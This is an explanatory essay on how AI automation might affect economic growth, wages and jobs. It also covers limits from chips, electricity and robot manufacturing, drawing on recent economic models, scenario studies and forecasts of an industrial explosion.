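| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
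| Growth of the economy | 2.0% at first, 2.5% by 2075 | 4.2% at first, above 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run result if machines can do every task | Explosion, but far in the future | Explosion around 2060 |

In the model, an explosion means that income per person becomes infinite on a particular date. No real economy can do that, so the date is best read as when something outside the model would have to stop growth from accelerating. Under the first setting, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For the next 75 years, it also makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3 percent.

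Jones and Tonetti mark the draft as preliminary. In slides from May 2026, Jones puts growth in 2040 at 13 percent under the faster setting. That setting starts from a growth rate about twice the US average over the last 150 years, so it describes an economy in which AI has already had a large effect.

### Can research go after the weak links?

The slow results come from a model fitted to a period before today's AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will persuade people who expect rapid change. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, because whoever removes a bottleneck can earn the most.

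The incentive to do this is not new, though. Builders and hospitals have wanted to save labour for decades, but much of their work has remained hard to automate. For Coey's argument to change the forecast, AI would have to make automating that work easier as well as more profitable.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. The human workforce grows slowly, but a company can buy more AI workers much as it buys more machines. In the equation for each task, AI labour would be a third way of getting the work done:

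Yᵢ = human work + machine work + AI work

Unlimited digital workers would help most where the weak links are cognitive, for example if a firm has too few people who can check contracts. They would help less with the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused elderly patient with dementia through the night. Digital workers could advise an electrician but could not do the physical work of pulling cables through a wall.

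Someone who expects capable general-purpose robots by 2030 could therefore accept the weak-link formula and still reject the slow forecast. If robots also did the electrician's work, some tasks might still limit production, but those tasks would no longer need people.

Coey still worries that AI may change quantities the model treats as fixed. For example, if AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, it might become easier to build new ideas on old ones. Data that end in 2023 or earlier cannot show whether this is happening. But Coey concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building a model with them.

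### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model in which AI research has a special role. They divide the economy into sectors whose discoveries help one another. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then help software researchers test more ideas.

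Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, which creates a technological loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic loop. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Even if software progress could not keep accelerating on its own, feedback from other sectors might be enough to sustain the acceleration.

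In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, which they define as growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if machines take over further tasks fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti's equations help to explain how that is possible. Let x be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, this raises the productivity of labour by about x/(1−σ) a year, as long as there are enough machines for the tasks people leave. With σ at 0.3, the result for different speeds is:

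| Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Time until half are left | Yearly gain in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 years | 2.4% |
| 5% | 14 years | 7% |
| 17% | 4 years | 24% |

The first row is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US private business since 1950, and the others are hypothetical. Weak links limit how much AI can add to output by doing a fixed set of tasks, but that limit rises as AI takes on more tasks. Both camps can therefore accept that weak links exist. They disagree about how fast the remaining ones will disappear, and past trends can't be used to predict that if AI departs from them.

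The results depend heavily on the choice of model. Anton Korinek co-wrote the paper with the six-year singularity and also, with Jones, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. In the working paper, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the most extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues note that research in this second model makes people more productive but does not automate further tasks, so their estimate is probably too low. Neither result shows whether the feedback is strong in the real economy, because the first model includes the loop by assumption and the second mostly leaves it out.

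### Small gains in output, large losses for workers

Workers could lose work to AI even if economic growth is slow. Suppose an insurer pays $10 to have a person check a document and could pay $9.80 to have AI do it. If the insurer switches, it saves 20 cents, but the worker loses $10 of work. If such tasks make up a tenth of all costs in the economy, switching them all raises productivity by about 0.2 percent while moving a tenth of all spending from wages to AI.

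When only some tasks are automated, the change in wages depends on two opposing effects. The scale effect pushes wages up because cheaper tasks lower the cost of production, so output grows and firms need more of the tasks that people still do. The reallocation effect pushes wages down because workers who have lost their tasks compete for the remaining ones.

An invented example shows why wages might first rise and then fall. An economy spends equal amounts on machines, office workers and people in physical jobs. The two groups of workers are the same size and earn the same pay. AI then makes all office work free, and the office workers gradually move into physical jobs, which they do as well as anyone else. The figures come from the weak-link formula, with the starting values set to 100.

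| Stage | Output (σ = 0.5) | Wage in physical jobs (σ = 0.5) | Wage in physical jobs (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Office work is free, nobody has moved | 150 | 225 | 178 |
| Half the office workers have moved | 180 | 144 | 78 |
| All the office workers have moved | 200 | 100 | 37 |
| All have moved, and there are twice as many machines | 300 | 225 | 178 |

At first, physical workers do extremely well because AI does plenty of office work to go with their own. A builder no longer waits for plans, permits or invoices, so each hour on site is worth more. Then former office workers move into physical jobs. This doubles the number of people on building sites but not the number of cranes or trucks, so each extra person adds less. With σ at 0.5, output ends up twice as high as before AI, but wages return to their original level and the owners of machines receive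 the entire gain. With σ at 0.3, wages fall by 63 percent.

In the last row, the economy has doubled its stock of machines and wages have fully recovered, so whether workers gain depends on how quickly investment follows automation. The example is extreme because it has AI making all office work free at once and lets everyone retrain as a builder. In practice, AI would spread slowly through firms, giving investment more time to catch up.

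### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues study the same forces in a more realistic model, in which AI costs money, investment responds to profits and displaced workers have to search for jobs. They divide workers into those in cognitive occupations, who make up 62 percent of US employment, and everyone else. In the model, AI affects only the cognitive group.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
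|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of the work on those tasks involves AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| How much of that AI work replaces people instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The first four rows are assumptions and the last is a result. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and the median answers led to results close to those in the substantial scenario.

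In that scenario, AI assists with or takes over 12 percent of the economy's human tasks, and productivity rises by only about 3 percent. If investors supplied as much capital as firms wanted at an unchanged rate of return, the average wage would be 5.5 percent higher than without AI. Because capital takes time to build, its owners earn a higher return for a while, and the wage gain is only 1.9 percent.

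In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Electricians and other non-cognitive workers probably gain so much partly because it is hard for cognitive workers to move into their occupations. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move between the two groups, and the extreme scenario makes such moves much harder. As more people switched, wages in the two groups would converge, as in the example of the builders.

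In this model, if AI raises both wages and output, cognitive employment falls by a smaller percentage than GDP rises. An economy that gained 2 percent from AI would then have a net loss of less than 2 percent of its cognitive jobs. If wages fall, the percentage of jobs lost can be larger than the rise in output. In the example with σ at 0.3, all the office jobs disappear while output rises by only 48 percent. GDP figures are therefore a useful check on displacement only when combined with wage data.

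The model may understate the harm to people who change occupation, because workers in it earn the full wage of their new group from the first day. An accountant who becomes an apprentice electrician would usually start with much less. The model also leaves out robots and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and others lose their jobs as a result.

The three scenarios differ mostly after 2027. The small effects seen so far are therefore compatible with all three, as Korinek and colleagues point out.

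### What if tasks keep disappearing?

The scenarios stop in 2030, when people still do many tasks that AI cannot. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages as machines do increasingly hard tasks. They define AGI more broadly than most forecasters, as AI that can do every task people can.

In one model, machines take over tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. The outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something left to do, and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, because nobody has a reason to pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that can do everything the worker can.

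Wages could also fall long before that point. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation gets too far ahead, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks with too few machines to work with, as on the crowded building sites. The speed of research therefore matters in itself, because wages might rise throughout if the tasks were automated over forty years but fall for much of the time if it took only five.

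If AI also speeds up general productivity growth by making research faster, both workers and owners of capital may gain. But some inputs, such as land, can't be produced in larger quantities. For example, a farm with free AI managers and more labourers still has the same number of fields. If such inputs hold back growth, they can make the fall in wages worse.

### An occupation that loses half its tasks

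Averages for the whole economy are a poor guide to what happens to any particular job. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) argues that technology's effect on employment depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, and supports this with the history of the US textile, steel and car industries. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 2 percent. Demand is elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

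Imagine 1,000 translators who charge $100 per document, all of which is pay for their time. AI automates half of their tasks, halving the time a translator spends on each document. Their hourly pay stays the same, and competition forces them to pass the saving on to customers. The price falls to $50 if the AI is free, or to $60 if it costs $10 per document.

| Elasticity of demand | Documents sold if AI is free (before = 100) | Translators needed if AI is free | Translators needed if AI costs $10 |
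|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inelastic) | 141 | 707 | 645 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 833 |
| 2 (elastic) | 400 | 2,000 | 1,389 |

If demand is inelastic, customers order a few more documents and about 300 translators lose their work. If demand is elastic, companies start translating manuals and web pages they previously left untranslated, and the number of translators doubles. The same AI doing the same tasks can therefore shrink one occupation and enlarge another. This may be why software developers' share of US employment has risen while call-centre employment has fallen.

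If the AI costs $10 per document, demand needs an elasticity of about 1.36, instead of 1, to keep everyone employed. Demand that is elastic today may also become less elastic. Once companies have translated everything they want to read, a further price cut will bring in little extra work.

Pay may also change. Korinek and colleagues cite research by the economists Autor and Thompson, who find that the effect on pay depends on which half of the tasks AI takes. If AI writes the routine drafts and people handle the legal subtleties, the job requires more expertise and pays better. If AI handles the subtleties and people format the pages, more people can do the job and its wage falls.

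Jones makes a similar contrast between radiologists and Uber drivers. Automating three-quarters of a radiologist's tasks could raise radiologists' pay, because the remaining quarter becomes more valuable. A self-driving car does all of a driver's main task, so drivers don't benefit even if cheaper rides lead passengers to take many more of them. The translators would be in the same position as the drivers if a later model could do the other half of their job. Even if customers then had ten times as many documents translated, none of the extra work would go to a translator.

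## Are there enough chips and electricity to replace workers at scale?

An AI that could do all of a translator's work would still need chips to run on. Developers use the same kinds of chips to train new models and run experiments, so using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the others. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, gives a very rough guess that a leading developer uses 60 percent of its compute to serve customers, 30 percent for training and 10 percent for experiments.

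Running AI researchers also takes compute away from those other uses. Inference Magazine points out that if experiments are the scarce input, a developer should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. OpenAI evidently thinks AI is worth the compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

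### The compute-cost ceiling

Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note from a trading firm, uses this scarcity to argue against mass displacement. Replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more compute than firms use now. If many firms tried it at once, they would bid up the price of compute, and they would stop automating wherever a person became cheaper than the compute. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls this limit the compute-cost ceiling.

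A firm saves money by giving a piece of work to AI only if

p × c + m < w × h

Here p is the price of using one chip for an hour, c is the number of chip-hours the work takes, and m is the cost of checking the result. The worker's hourly pay is w, and h is the number of hours the worker would need. The table uses invented numbers and sets m to zero.

| Piece of work | Worker's pay for it | Chip-hours AI needs | AI is cheaper if a chip-hour costs less than |
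|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a contract | $150 | 5 | $30 |
| Settling an insurance claim | $20 | 2 | $10 |
| Answering a customer's email | $2 | 0.5 | $4 |

At $3 per chip-hour, AI is cheaper than people for emails, claims and contract review. If heavy demand pushes the price to $6, people are cheaper for emails, and at $12 they are cheaper for claims too, but contract review stays automated. Scarce chips therefore go to the work where they save the most pay, while people do the rest. More work can be automated whenever new chips bring the price down or better software reduces the chip-hours needed.

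If displaced workers accept lower wages, people become cheaper than AI for more tasks and automation stops sooner. The limit on chips and electricity would then protect some jobs, but at lower pay.

### How quickly is supply growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is slower than during a surge in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The rates differ because running an agent also depends on memory and the links between chips. The 4.6 figure comes from an index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that includes both.

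New generations of chips can run many more agents on the same amount of power. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 system can run about 61,400 agents per megawatt, compared with 2,600 for the older H200. The testing company Artificial Analysis gets such figures by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. But firms can replace old chips with new ones only once, so agent capacity may not grow 4.6-fold every year.

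To make an AI chip, one factory prints the processor on a silicon wafer, other factories make stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. Epoch AI counts a separate manufacturing lag for each component. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) identifies memory as the current bottleneck. If a company buys more processors than it has memory for, the extra processors don't give it more AI workers.

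The finished chips then need a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity, either from the grid or from on-site generators such as gas turbines. Chan and colleagues describe the manufacturing and construction cycles behind new hardware as "years-long", whereas developers can put better software to use almost immediately.

*Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October 2026. Forty of the sites, totalling more than 24 gigawatts, were due to open in 2027, and most of those were over half finished. A research breakthrough in early 2027 would therefore come too late to add many data centres that year, though it could get more work out of those already being built.

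In January 2026, all the AI chips in the world needed a little over 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. SemiAnalysis had forecast 43 gigawatts of new capacity for 2027, equal to about 39 data centres of that size. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would be built, but the forty sites alone nearly reach that.

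Ontiveros and colleagues expect that the shortage could move to chips if the buildings open on time. Chip supply can sometimes grow very quickly. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled.

### How many workers could the chips replace?

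If the world's chips could run the equivalent of 10 million full-time workers today, reaching one billion would require a hundredfold increase. At 4.6-fold growth a year, that would take ln(100) / ln(4.6), or about three years. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take about five.

| Years from now | Millions of AI workers at 2.5-fold growth | Millions of AI workers at 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
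| 1 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 63 | 212 |
| 3 | 156 | 973 |
| 4 | 391 | 4,477 |
| 5 | 977 | 20,596 |

The figure of 10 million is an assumption, and it may be too low. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of at least millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's compute, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the time a person would need for a day's work. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million.

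That estimate assumes today's running costs and that OpenAI stops serving customers. 500,000 tokens per worker per day may also be too few. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* calculates that Meta's employees were each using about a million output tokens a day while still doing their own jobs. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy about 5 million output tokens from one of Anthropic's large models. At 5 million tokens per worker per day, OpenAI could run only 2 million AI workers.

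Li and Bye instead start from the memory chips that manufacturers are likely to ship from 2025 to 2027. They estimate that the resulting hardware, running today's best models, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The US has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents. Because each agent can work around the clock, it supplies the weekly hours of 4.2 full-time workers, so together the agents would supply the hours of 8 billion. These figures measure only hours and don't show whether the agents could do the jobs. Agents also often work faster than people, and the quality of their work varies.

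### How much electricity would a billion AI workers use?

The electricity needed also depends on the model. At 61,400 agents per megawatt, each agent uses about 16 watts. Matching the hours of a billion full-time workers would take 238 million agents running nonstop. They would use about 4 gigawatts before cooling, less than a tenth of the capacity under construction.

Li and Bye's figures imply that an agent running on a top model needs 11 to 57 times as much hardware as one running on DeepSeek's model. If electricity use rises in proportion, replacing a billion workers would take roughly 44 to 220 gigawatts. The data centres now under construction might just cover the low end of that range if they ran nothing else. Electricity could therefore severely limit how many workers the largest models replace, but it would hardly limit smaller models. Chips that use less power per agent would raise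 both limits.

### Are today's prices close to wages?

Li and Bye also estimate that if only 20 percent of the hardware served paying customers at today's prices, developers would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. That hardware would do as many hours of work as 28 million to 140 million workers. Customers would therefore pay $19,000 to $190,000 for a year of full-time work by a top AI model, depending on how the two ranges are paired.

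This crude calculation suggests that the ceiling already matters for low-paid work. An AI that costs $60,000 a year and works at human speed is too expensive to replace a call-centre agent in Manila, though it would be far cheaper than a lawyer in New York. If it worked five times as fast as a person, a year of one person's work would cost $12,000. A smaller model might do it for much less.

### Does AI use less compute per task over time?

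Etzioni thinks the ceiling will not last long. He calls it only "a speed bump" because the cost per token of running language models has fallen about tenfold a year. The annual State of AI Report, as summarised in PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), supports him. It found that the cost of getting the same benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or almost thirteenfold a year.

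But a firm that automates a harder job usually needs a better model, and it can't predict what that model will cost from the price of one that only matches last year's performance. Etzioni concedes that the cost per task has fallen more slowly than the cost per token, because newer models use more tokens to reason about each question.

*The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), a follow-up note for Citadel Securities, argues that the compute a task needs grows with the square of its complexity, because an agent has to take account of everything it has read and done so far at each step. If the first step takes one unit of compute, the second two units and so on, a 10-step task takes 55 units and a 20-step task takes 210, almost four times as much. In practice, models store much of their earlier work instead of redoing it, and part of the compute for each token is the same however long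 the task is. Flight's rule therefore fits very long tasks best and probably overstates the compute needed for short ones, such as answering an email.

Flight's main example is Uber, whose chief technology officer said in April that the company had already used up its expected AI budget. If Uber had spent a full year's budget by 14 April, it was spending about 3.5 times as fast as planned. This shows that firms can underestimate how much AI they will use, but it isn't evidence that AI costs more than the workers it might replace. Uber may have overspent because its engineers found the tools worth using.

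The next table combines the two sides' claims with the growth in hardware to show how long it would take to get from 10 million AI workers to one billion.

| Compute needed per task | Hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | Hardware grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 20.6 years | 5.5 years |
| Stays the same | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Halves every year | 2.9 years | 2.1 years |
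| Falls by 90 percent every year | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |

The last row uses Etzioni's rate but is too optimistic, because some of the price fall came from better chips, which the table already counts. Even so, changes in compute per task could matter more than the difference between the two hardware forecasts. If automated research halves the compute that a model needs, the number of AI workers can double within weeks, with no new factory or power station. Faster software research can therefore shorten the delay from scarce chips and electricity more directly than the other delays covered so far, such as reorganising an insurer, which would take just as long as before.

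### Shortage or glut?

The ceiling works only if compute is scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens has been growing roughly tenfold. Google's use has grown even faster, from 9.7 trillion tokens a month to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years, or about 18-fold a year, according to *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges* (Jing, 2026). Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand for compute because small models use much less compute per token than large ones. But Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.

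Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power to make the largest models more expensive, while everyday users switch to smaller ones that quickly catch up with what the largest can do today. Anthropic has already reduced customers' quotas at busy times. If that pattern continues, the shortage will protect people whose work AI could do only by running the newest models for hours at a time, such as senior engineers. It will give much less protection to people who handle routine claims or emails, because a small model may be good enough to replace them.

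Li and Bye see the opposite risk, that there will be more AI agents than work for them if customers don't arrive fast enough. The leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, well below the $2.6 trillion or more that a fifth of the planned hardware could earn at today's prices.

A glut of compute is most likely if firms take years to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Compute would then be cheap, and the limit on its supply would hardly matter. A severe shortage is most likely if firms adopt AI very quickly. The delays from compute and adoption therefore should not simply be added together, because each is longest when the other is short.

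### Research or customers?

Developers could also leave employers short of compute by keeping more of it for themselves. If AI researchers were close to setting off an intelligence explosion, a company might decide that running another experiment was more valuable than using the same compute to answer a million emails.

Suppose a developer cut the share of its compute serving customers from 60 percent to 30 percent to do more research. If its total compute grew 4.6-fold a year, new hardware would make up the loss to customers in about five and a half months. At 2.5-fold growth, it would take about nine months. Making up a cut from 60 to 6 percent would take about a year and a half at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one. Employers would wait less if the extra research produced more efficient models.

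A developer would find a cut that deep hard to afford, because it needs customers' money to pay for chips. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and finds that the bill has been growing fourfold a year. Other companies could also serve some of the customers a developer turned away. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, and the rest could run other companies' models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. If they come to control most of the world's AI compute, their decisions about how much to use for research could determine how many AI workers everyone else can hire.

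## How quickly could machines take over physical work?

An AI bookkeeper needs only chips and electricity, but an AI that replaces a nurse or a roofer also needs a machine to control, such as a robot, a self-driving vehicle or a remote-controlled crane. Once the chips exist, a developer can copy a model onto a million of them almost immediately. Building a million robots takes much longer, because companies first have to mine metal, make motors and joints, and build factories.

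Suppose robots could do the work of a billion people, with one robot replacing each person. If factories made 10 million robots a year, replacing them all would take a century. If output started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, it would take about seven years. Starting at 1 million a year instead would add about three more. How fast production can grow therefore matters more than how many robots factories make today.

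Some researchers think machines' capacity for physical work could grow extremely fast, because robots and automated factories could build more robots and factories. They call this an industrial explosion.

### From directing workers to replacing them

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar divide such an explosion into three stages.

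| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Rough estimate of speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People who follow instructions from AI | A one-time, roughly tenfold rise in output |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines that AI controls | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks at the limit |

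AI could start directing people before robots get any better. On a building site, workers might wear phones whose cameras let the AI spot mistakes as they happen. The AI could also send the plumbers elsewhere when the roofers fall behind.

Davidson and Hadshar get the tenfold gain by multiplying three guesses. Coaching would make the average manual worker about twice as productive, better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive, and office workers who switch to manual jobs would double the number of manual workers. The product is 12, which they round to about 10.

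This is probably too high. The best firms are more productive partly because they have the best workers, so the first two guesses overlap. They may also have better machines, which other firms wouldn't get from good advice alone. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data show a much smaller gap once machines and materials are counted as well as labour. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs.

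People still have jobs at this stage, whatever the size of the gain. Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to do physical work because their cognitive work is no longer useful. Cognitive occupations make up 62 percent of US employment in Korinek and colleagues' model, so if about three in five people in those occupations moved to other ones, the number of workers in the other occupations would double. Net displacement could then be small even though tens of millions of people had lost office jobs. Their new jobs might pay badly, as in the earlier example of office workers who crowd onto building sites with too few cranes.

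Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to replace office workers before robots replace manual workers. Physical tasks are more varied than the tasks in AI research, and companies have much less data about them. Office work produces documents and meeting notes, but recording how a plumber works is expensive.

They also expect robots, once good enough, to spread more slowly than AI. A newly trained AI can run as millions of copies straight away, while the first million good robots would take years to build. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI software doubles in efficiency every year or less. They guess that the doubling time for robot technology is one to four years.

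The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think self-reproducing robots might double their number in about one year. US manufacturers' machines and buildings are worth about twice what the manufacturers produce in a year. If they made only more machines and buildings, they would need about two years to double their stock, and running day and night under better management could reduce that to one year.

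Growth would then speed up as experience made robots cheaper to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, and the first three doublings took a year each, there would be 8 times as many robots after three years and 64 times as many after four and a half.

The estimate for nanotechnology is far more speculative. It relies on how quickly animals reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but not that they could also do industrial work such as building power stations.

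### How fast can factories build more factories?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar one-year figure from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. For example, they show how much electricity and ore aluminium smelters buy, and how much aluminium goes into planes. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns. The latest detailed US tables cover about 400 industries and describe 2017, because the government takes years to compile them.

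Binder uses the tables to work out how fast an economy could grow if it used everything it made to build more capacity. For example, an economy that makes only machines might own $100 of them, which make $100 of new machines a year. It uses up $30 of the new machines as materials and $10 to replace worn-out ones, so $60 is left to add to the stock. The economy can therefore grow at a rate of 60 percent a year, which doubles it in about 14 months.

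With hundreds of industries, the same calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. A is how much of each product the industries use up per dollar of output, and D is what they need to replace worn-out capital. B is the stock of machines and buildings they need per dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The value of g that solves the equation is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. Economists call it the Von Neumann growth rate.

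Real economies grow far more slowly because they run out of workers. An owner who doubles the number of machines in a factory gains little without more workers to run them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder removes this limit by adding robots and compute to the inputs that industries buy. The economy can then make its own workers and reinvest much more of its output.

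The technical version of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds one complication at a time. The table shows how many years output takes to double. In the right-hand column, factories run day and night but still stop for maintenance.

| What the model includes | Factories run as much as now | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and compute | 1.2 | 0.9 |
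| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline figure of about a year leaves out the last row, how much people consume. Consumption matters more than any of the physical obstacles and is the hardest to predict. Binder thinks rivalry would push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, because after only two years a country that reinvested everything would have twice the output of a rival that started at the same size but reinvested half.

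Binder also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. The technical version doesn't quite support that. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much compute, the doubling time at current operating hours would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy can double every year only if it consists largely of industries that make capital goods, such as machinery, metals and buildings. For the US economy to grow that fast, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to about 17 percent of output, construction from about 5 to 20 percent, and primary metals from 0.6 to 7 percent.

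Binder therefore also models the transition, using 71 broader industries. In this model, a planner decides how much each industry invests, without letting anyone's consumption fall below today's level. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand.

| Years for the output of utilities to double | First doubling | Second | Third |
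|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current operating hours | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Robots and compute cost money, current hours | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Robots and compute cost money, day and night | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

These scenarios assume that construction causes no delays and that people consume no more than they do now. In a more realistic version of the day-and-night scenario, the economy invests half its output and new capital starts working after half a year. The first doubling then takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 years.

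The first doubling takes longest because there are too few machines for making machines. A new power station needs turbines, transformers and construction equipment. The companies that make these are a small part of the economy, and they have to expand their own factories before they can supply many more power stations. That takes more machine tools, which are also scarce. Machinery output can double within months because it starts so low, but electricity output can't grow much until the extra machinery is available.

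In the model, investing more than about 70 percent of output brings almost no extra speed, because machine makers are already expanding as fast as they can. Even perfect recycling of existing capital would save only a few months, because most of it is in houses, shops, hospitals and other things that people still use.

The boom might be good for many manual workers at first. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and the pay of construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. Electricians could therefore be in great demand for several years after AI becomes able, in principle, to do their job.

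Binder also points out that this kind of growth doesn't depend on automating every job, since factories can build more factories even if childcare isn't automated. This makes the growth forecast more robust but less informative about displacement. Physical output could double several times while most nurses and childminders kept their jobs. Davidson and Hadshar likewise expect the first autonomous robots to specialise in making more robots, because that work would be the most valuable. Machinists and builders would then face competition from robots before care workers did.

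### Would a real economy follow the model?

The most important assumption is that machines can do all the necessary work from the first day. Binder argues that this follows from AGI, since an AI that can do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would understand the physical world well enough to control a robot. People have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, such as handling radioactive material, since the 1940s, so the hardware already exists and the missing part is the controller.

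That is a reasonable argument about what AGI could eventually do, but it doesn't establish when. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. The tables, which date from 2017, describe what happens after full automation and can't show whether it is five or fifty years away.

Partial automation might be enough for rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task. If it were repairing high-voltage cables, former warehouse workers could do little of the work for the first few years, and there would be displacement and a labour shortage at the same time.

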